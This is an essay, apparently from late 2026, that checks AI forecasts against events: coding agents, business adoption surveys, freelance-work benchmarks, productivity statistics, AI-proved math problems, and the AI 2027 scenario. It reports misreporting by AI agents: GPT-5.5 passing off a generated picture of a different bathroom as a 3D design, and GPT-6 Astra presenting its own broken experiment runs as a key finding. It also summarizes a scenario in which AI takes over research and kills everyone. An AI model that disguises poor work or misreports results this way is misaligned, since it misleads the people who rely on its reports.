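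A rejected fix can still be useful, since a maintainer can often ask for changes. AI-written code has also improved. Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but roughly as good by May 2026. They were judging their own company's product, although its engineers also have to work with the code.

The clearest sign of what had changed by then was that people began rewriting very large programs with AI. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and sold it to Anthropic in December 2025. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving Bun's code, about 535,000 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude did the work in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

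At 500 lines an hour, reading all 535,000 lines would take more than 1,000 hours, and 11 days have only 264, so the engineer had to rely on automatic checks. Bun was well suited to this because most of its tests are JavaScript or TypeScript programs, which should give the same results whichever language Bun is written in.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Estimates of that kind were off by about 40 percentage points in METR's trial, but even if a team could have done the job in half the time the engineer thought, the saving would still be large.

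Rewriting an existing program is close to an ideal job for AI. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, so any difference in how they behave is likely a mistake. Someone building a new product has no existing program to compare it with and has to find out what users want.

### A lag of about two years

A fair starting point for measuring the lag is March 2024, when the startup Cognition presented Devin, an agent that could take a bug report and write a fix by itself. Devin resolved about 14% of a sample of SWE-bench problems. By late 2025, developers were turning down paid work rather than do it without AI, which suggests that they relied on agents for some tasks. By mid-2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code, and one engineer could trust it with half a million lines. Coding agents therefore took about two years to go from demonstration to dependable use,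 provided that a person still directs and reviews the work. Self-driving cars took six to ten years to go from a convincing demonstration to a public service.

The wait for agents that work without human supervision has lasted two years and nine months so far. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

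Automatic tests shortened the lag by helping both to train agents and to correct their work. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and tests can score millions of attempts without human review. Tests also let an agent find its mistakes while it works. If an agent has a 50% chance on each attempt, the attempts are independent and the tests catch every failure, four tries bring its chance of success to 94%. GPT-5's results at its horizon show why simple repetition achieves less than that. If an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third and has even odds on the rest, four tries bring its overall chance to only 65%. An error message is more useful than another blind attempt, because the agent can use it to work out what to fix.

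Tests also made the agents' work much easier to check. A programmer can run thousands of tests within an hour, while a car maker would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Programmers also need far less certainty, because an error rate that would be intolerable in a car or an X-ray report is often only annoying in a web app. Software teams can release a new version to a few users first, and they keep every earlier version of their code, so they can usually undo a bad change in minutes.

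Software still needs human reviewers, even though code can be checked automatically and changes can be undone. Anthropic found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic as agents write more code. Undoing a change restores the code, but it doesn't recover a customer's leaked password or reverse a payment, so companies have good reason to keep checking the code that handles passwords and payments long after they stop reading the rest.

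## AI in ordinary businesses

In early January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies", according to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025). He also wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond this, at superintelligence, according to the excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *The Intelligence Revolution* (2025). The same week Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at a trade show that every company's IT department would become "the HR department of AI agents", but gave no date.

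Altman hedged with "may", and "the first AI agents" is an easy condition to meet. Coding agents met it at some software companies in 2025. For companies in general, the forecast was too early. It allowed about 12 months, and after 23 there are still no clear signs that agents have changed what most companies produce, so the waiting-time ratio is at least 1.9. Karpathy was closer in October 2025, when he told Patel to expect a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them.

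### What the surveys count

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. About half of employees use AI, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) covers profit.

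| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses that use AI | About 25% |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| McKinsey | Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37%, flat |

The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a bank as one business each, and most businesses are small. Suppose a town has nine shops with five workers each and one company with 100. If only the company uses AI, 10% of the town's businesses use it, but 69% of its workers have an employer that does. In late 2025, the bureau also broadened its survey question from whether a business used AI to produce goods or services to whether it used AI in any business function. The share of businesses reporting AI use jumped from about 10% to about 17%, so comparing figures from before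 and after the change exaggerates the growth.

Gallup's 53% includes people who use AI only a few times a year. Daily use is a better sign that people depend on a tool, and fewer than a third of the users in that 53% report it.

McKinsey's respondents have to estimate what profits would have been without AI, which few companies measure. In the 2025 edition, most of those who saw an effect put it at less than 5% of operating profit. Profit can also stay flat while productivity rises. If every accounting firm cuts its costs by a tenth and competition forces them to lower their fees, the clients get the benefit. The flat 37% is good evidence that few companies have gained an advantage from AI, but weaker evidence that their employees get no more done.

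### Tests built from paid work

Companies may get little from AI because they use it badly, or because it can't yet do their work. The Remote Labor Index tests the second explanation with 240 projects that freelancers completed for real clients, such as an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects span 23 fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human judges compare it with the freelancer's version, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

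When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of its freelance projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. News reports such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put Fable 5 at 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects.

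Some of the improvement came from a better setup. The testers gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized drafts and sent them back. An employer could provide the same setup, so the later scores better show what the models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since July.

A client would save little even at the best of these scores. The freelancers earned about $600 per project on average, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each. If it spent the full amount every time and succeeded on 15.8% of projects, each acceptable result would cost about $950. The real cost is lower, because many attempts use less than the full budget, but someone also has to pick out the good results.

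AI can't yet check finished work reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, tuned it on work from older AI models and then tested it on work from newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects it accepted were not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 was asked to design a bathroom in 3D. It built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a different bathroom. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file and looking at the shapes.

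The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元, but the agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that every extra step in a task adds a chance of failure. The agents couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A manager therefore can't use the length of a job to predict whether an agent can do it.

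Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, since an editor would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The unmet requirements were often the hardest ones. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

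Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center, so a company that would otherwise hire a contractor for that job might already use them. The models tended to stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

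If the two rounds are comparable, the best score for an Anthropic model rose by 17 points in about a month, while the number of tasks it could take over stayed at zero. Epoch's choice of tasks also keeps that number low, because its staff had removed a simple charting task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try. They now partly automate that step. Rising scores have little economic effect until a task passes the threshold, after which people can hand it over quickly.

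An AI that passed every task in a benchmark would still not automate a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI that scores higher on tests like the Remote Labor Index to be more useful, but they think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could replace a profession. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

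### Electric motors in factories

Economists faced a similar puzzle with computers. Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David responded in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had gone through the same phase.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners had to put machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, and the whole system had to turn even if only a few machines were in use. The first owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

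The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-story factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one for repairs without stopping the rest. The change took decades. The first central power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not reach half until around 1920. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s. David calculated that the spread of motors could statistically account for about half of the increase.

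The owners had good reasons to wait. An old factory that still made money was worth keeping until it wore out, and electricity was expensive at first. Engineers also had to discover the best layout for an electric factory.

Many companies now use AI much as the first factory owners used the large electric motor. They give employees a chatbot but don't change the order of the work, the approvals or the meetings. If an insurance claim takes ten working days and an employee spends two hours on it, halving those two hours barely speeds up the claim. To make the process faster, the company would need to change its rules about who checks what.

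David wrote that the comparison would have many limitations if people took it literally. AI has two large advantages over the motor. It runs on computers that companies already own, so they don't need new buildings. An agent that could do everything a remote employee does would also fit into the existing organization, as a new hire does. Altman's phrase "join the workforce" suggests such an agent. Today's agents, which score 15.8% on freelance projects, are far from that, so companies have to reorganize around what the agents can't do.

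### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization costs money before it pays off, and official statistics miss much of the investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modeled this in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Statisticians record a company's purchase of a machine as an investment, but when its staff spend a year redesigning procedures, cleaning up data and training one another, statisticians record the wages as a cost and usually don't record the improved organization as an asset. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped path. It falls at first, then rises by more than it should because the company is profiting from an asset missing from the statistics.

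Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and reorganize the company around AI. In the third year, those ten return to production, and the 100 workers together make 110 units. The company gave up 20 units of output to reorganize, and it needs, say, five units a year to cover depreciation and interest on that investment.

| Year | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
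|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 110 | 0 | 110 | 105 |

Corrected productivity counts the reorganization as output in the years when staff do it, and afterwards counts its yearly cost of five units as an input (110 ÷ 105 ≈ 1.05). The official figures would show a 10% fall and then a 22% jump, although productivity actually stayed flat for two years and then rose by 5%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the same correction for computers and software would have put US productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017.

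*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, provides some direct evidence of this pattern for AI. It uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, especially older businesses. Early adopters later grew faster, but this finding covers only those that survived. The AI was mostly industrial software from before ChatGPT.

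Companies also seem to be spending on AI projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Some of this spending may be the kind of investment the model describes, though both companies benefit if people think demand is growing.

The J-curve is easy to misuse because a technology that never raises productivity also begins with costs and no gains, so flat productivity alone can't show whether gains will come later. To find out, researchers have to follow individual companies and see whether those that reorganized first eventually become more productive than the rest.

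### Is AI raising productivity already?

AI makes some workers more productive. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. Customer support suits AI because the same problems recur and an agent reads each suggestion before it goes to the customer.

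Such gains have added up to little across the economy so far. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming used American workers' reports of time saved to estimate that generative AI saved 1.6% of all working hours and might have raised productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. These figures could easily be too high, because METR's trial with developers showed that workers can overestimate how much time AI saves them.

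There is little sign that chatbots have changed pay or working hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their earnings and hours. Chatbot users said they saved about 3% of their time, but the records ruled out average effects larger than about 2% on earnings or hours. The study did not measure output, so the workers may have done more in the same hours for the same pay. Its data also end in 2024, before AI agents became useful.

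*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, covers nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Brynjolfsson took the opposite view in the *Financial Times* in February 2026. He estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and argued that the country was moving into the rising part of the J-curve. One good year is weak evidence for this, since US productivity also jumped in 2020 and fell in 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI.

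Even a real effect of AI would be hard to detect in national figures. If every employee who now uses AI daily got a tenth more done, total output would rise by 1.6%. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT, that is 0.4% a year, much less than the normal year-to-year variation in productivity growth. AI has most likely raised productivity by around 1%, with most of the gain in a few occupations such as programming and customer support. Both the company surveys and the national statistics are compatible with that estimate.

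### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

AI is spreading faster than personal computers or the internet did, measured by how many people have tried it. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 55% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. The figure was about 20% for personal computers three years after IBM introduced its PC in 1981, and about 30% for the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. AI has an advantage in this comparison because people can try a chatbot for free on a device they already have, while a personal computer cost more than $1,500 in 1981.

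In an earlier paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the same economists found that generative AI had spread at work only about as fast as the personal computer had.

More recent figures favor AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. AI companies' revenue has also grown unusually fast. Factory owners waited to adopt electricity partly because it was expensive at first, but businesses don't have that reason to wait with AI, which is cheap.

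Electricity is the hardest technology to compare with AI because the figures measure different things. Four years after ChatGPT, a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau, while 17 years after the first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power. But the Census Bureau's figure can include a business where only one employee uses a chatbot, whereas the motor figure measures how much of the work electricity did. The closest equivalent for AI may be the 1.6% of working hours that it saved in 2025. Companies have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted motors, but most have not begun to redesign their work, a process that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

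## Forecasts that expected too little progress

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and that Simon's deadline for a machine world champion was only two years away. Both statements were true. Many accounts of AI's history misreport this as a prediction that computers would never play good chess. In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT, and a computing newsletter mocked the defeat in a headline. Dreyfus complained in print that he had never said a computer could not play chess.

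The usual summary has some basis in Dreyfus's argument. He thought that good players sense which part of the board matters before they work through any moves, and that a program without this sense would have too many possible sequences of moves to examine. Deep Blue won without it by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Muehlhauser's verdict that Dreyfus was far too pessimistic about chess is therefore fair to his argument, though not to the sentence people usually quote. Armstrong and colleagues still call the critique as a whole "very prescient". Dreyfus gave no date, so we can't measure his error in years.

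### Contest problems and exams

Forecasts made since 2021 are easier to score, because many attach percentages to dates. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks, and he discussed the results in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from high school mathematics contests, and the best model at the time solved 7% of them. The forecasters' median was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast startlingly high and doubted that his own range would have included 50%.

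Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, so AI had almost reached the level predicted for 2025 in less than a quarter of the predicted time. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt wrote that the first year's results fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' ranges, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. Progress was slower than expected on only one of the four benchmarks, which tested whether image classifiers still work when someone alters the pictures to fool them.

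A larger exercise followed in 2022, when 169 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and subject experts took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

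| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems achieved the Olympiad result in July 2025, solving five of the six problems. The experts' median forecast had been 2030 and the superforecasters' 2035, so the waiting-time ratios (actual wait divided by predicted wait) are about 0.4 and 0.2.

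Better language models raise all four results together, so the superforecasters made something closer to one big mistake than to four. Their odds would make the combination a one-in-32,000 event only if the four outcomes were independent. The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so a general distrust of new technology can't explain both errors. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

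### How researchers moved their dates

AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform people. In each round it put the question to some of them in terms of tasks and to others in terms of occupations. These are the years by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can take over every occupation |
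|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines doing every task barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably take over every occupation, yet in 2023 researchers expected that to happen 69 years later. This gap is a reason to distrust both forecasts, neither of which can be checked yet.

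On a narrower question in 2016, researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050. AI took a little over a quarter of the predicted time. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90.

AI Impacts surveys a different group of researchers each time, so some of the change in its results may come from who replied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* avoids this problem by comparing answers from the same people. Participants rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 means a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06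 between 2025 and 2026, even though their forecasts of test scores were repeatedly too low during that time.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, in the survey that Epoch AI later reviewed. Most had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or X posts. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. This group was therefore especially likely to expect too much of AI in 2025.

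| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
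| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two rows have two starting values because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open (November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025), according to Dean and Lifland's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). This makes the FrontierMath forecast less impressive than it looks. Most of the 413 people ranked in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (275) answered after the announcement, so they had to foresee a rise to about 40% from 24%, rather than from 2%. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, answered a week before the announcement. She overestimated nearly every benchmark but underestimated FrontierMath.

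Some respondents guessed too low on Cybench because they thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. On SWE-bench Verified, they reasoned that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass 50%. That was sensible, but the forecast of 88% was ambitious, since all the models in Epoch AI's own tests had together solved 87% of the problems.

The AI Futures Project remarked that, because the benchmark medians were about right, human-level machines would "naively" be on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. This inference is weak because people who expected such machines after 2030 forecast the survey's questions about as well as those who expected them sooner. We therefore can't use the accuracy of their 2025 forecasts to judge which group is right about 2030.

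AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026. Respondents had until January 25 to answer, and the questions are about the end of the year, so there are no final results yet. Cotra published a separate list of forecasts in January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She expected that the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by December would be 24 hours. She also thought AI would probably still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that the first forecast already looked clearly too low by early March. By summer she thought the second was wrong too, though a closer look made that less clear.

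### Famous open problems

Mathematicians also expected their own benchmarks to stay difficult for longer than they did. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024 with problems at advanced undergraduate level and above. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who later helped with a harder set of problems recalls a feeling that the benchmark would stay difficult for years and that machines would not score above 5%. Within months, they were scoring 10% to 25%.

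Unlike those problems, which had known answers, the seven Millennium Prize Problems were unsolved when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. That June the institute's president said we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. Fifteen months later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the remaining six.

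The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents proved that it can, after working for 88 hours at a cost of several million dollars. A computer then checked each step of the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that software can verify. The agents built on a method that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. The proof covers fluids pushed by an outside force, which is one of the official versions of the problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people have the version without such a force in mind, and that OpenAI will not claim the prize.

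A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture followed in October. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even finding an answer slightly better than the standard approximations is intractable in general. Specialists had argued more about whether it was true than about when someone would prove it, so there are few forecasts to score. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. So AI finishing what people had started can't fully explain the speed of these results.

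On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passes several proof checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A 900-page draft proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, became public hours later, and mathematicians are still checking it.

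Several people had put dates or odds on such results:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, early 2025: perhaps a year and a half until his company solves a Millennium problem | OpenAI did it after 20 months |
| Metaculus forecasters, November 2025: someone solves the next one in September 2031 (median) | September 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters, June 2026: AI solves one by itself and a journal publishes it in December 2035 (median) | Proof in September 2026, with no journal publication yet |
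| Terence Tao, 2026: AI helps prove the Riemann hypothesis in perhaps 2050 | November 2026 |
| Superforecasters, autumn 2026: a 10% chance that another Millennium problem falls by the end of the year | November 2026 |

The two medians come from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose page *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows that only 17 people contributed to the one for AI. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, was speculating in conversation. The 10% forecast is not much of a mistake by itself, since events with a 10% chance do happen. Hassabis's forecast sounded the boldest but was the closest, with a waiting-time ratio of about 1.1, though he was wrong about the company.

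In 2025, a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2030. Both groups put it at about 20%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he put it at 40% by 2030 but only 2% by 2027. The panel counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which takes at least two years after publication. That rule made Mayland right about 2027, even though AI found a proof in 2026. It may also have lowered the panel's odds for 2030, which would make the 20% a weaker measure of how much progress the panel expected from AI.

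We can already score Tao's guess only because progress came sooner than Tao predicted, so it is weak evidence about forecasts in general. The 2022 tournament is better evidence because its organizers set the 2025 questions in advance and would have scored them whatever happened.

### Why these results came early

Nearly all of these forecasts were about demonstrations. An AI has to prove the Riemann hypothesis only once, whereas a driverless car has to manage every trip. Consistent with this explanation, the only benchmark in Steinhardt's contest with disappointing progress was the one that measured robustness.

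Checking proofs in Lean also takes little work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. The best one, an early version of GPT-6 Astra, solved two, and the others solved none. A radiology tool that failed 97% of the time would be useless, but mathematicians can tolerate that failure rate because Lean rejects the failed proofs. At that budget, each correct proof costs about $10,000, which is cheap for a result worth a paper in a good journal. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

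An ability can arrive late even when its results are easy to check. Anyone could check who had won a chess game in 1957, but Simon's forecast was still off by a factor of four. By the 2020s, unlike in 1957, a general method already worked and companies could spend heavily on extending it. In 2022 many forecasters seem to have judged Olympiad problems by how hard they are for people, which was a poor guide to how soon models would solve them. Mayland tried to correct for this when he considered the Millennium problems.

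Mayland was more cautious than the panel's experts about driverless cars. The experts expected them to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, and he expected 2.2%. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, so it would have to triple every year for three years to reach the experts' figure and double every year to reach his. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies still have to build the cars and deal with one regulator after another. Waymo's rides in California grew by 50% in the year to September 2026, which makes even his forecast look high.

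### Revenue

Revenue doesn't fit this explanation. Customers pay for AI to use it, so forecasting revenue is closer to forecasting deployment than capability. Yet 421 unusually optimistic people guessed about half the actual revenue for the end of 2025.

Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which combined OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 with newer numbers for other companies. By the end of that year, the true rate was about $6.4 billion. Cotra, who forecast $17 billion, thinks she multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate that seemed reasonable. If the median respondent did the same, they expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given a forecast of about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore explains about half of the miss in proportional terms. The other half came from underestimating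 growth, since revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

Revenue can grow this fast while most businesses barely use AI, because it also depends on how much each customer uses. A programmer who asked a chatbot ten questions a day in 2024 may now run several agents for hours, which costs more. Programmers will also pay for a tool that still makes mistakes, because they review its output anyway. If the growth is concentrated among such customers, that would explain why company surveys show weak effects despite the rising revenue.

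A more skeptical explanation is that customers are paying for benefits they only imagine, as the developers in METR's first trial might have, or that they buy AI because companies sell it below cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. But Anthropic's operating loss was only $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), so subsidies can't explain most of its sales. Imagined benefits could explain them only if customers kept making the same mistake as their bills multiplied.

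Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was a combined annual revenue rate of $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. OpenAI's annual rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). The two add up to about $118 billion even without xAI, but the sum is rough because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not. Cotra's median will probably be slightly too low, a much smaller miss than the year before. The total is only about 0.1% of the world's economic output, and OpenAI's share of it has hardly grown since September.

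## The AI 2027 scenario checked against events

Most of the forecasts scored so far covered a single test score, proof or sales figure. *AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, instead tells a story with dated events in which each advance helps bring about the next, and it gives figures for many of the steps. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's draft to make it more readable.

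The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 AI agents can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but they "struggle to get widespread usage" because they are unreliable. Late that year OpenBrain finishes a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. AI automates much of OpenBrain's coding in early 2026, and by mid-year the Chinese government is bringing the country's AI projects together. At the end of 2026, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast, and the leading company has annualized revenue of $55 billion.

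In the AI 2027 scenario, AI becomes better at coding than the best human programmers in March 2027. Over the rest of the year it takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. The scenario has two endings, a hopeful one in which developers slow down and another in which AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

### The most likely year and the median

The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for such AI to arrive, but they also thought it would more likely than not arrive later. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance doesn't reach 50% until late 2029.

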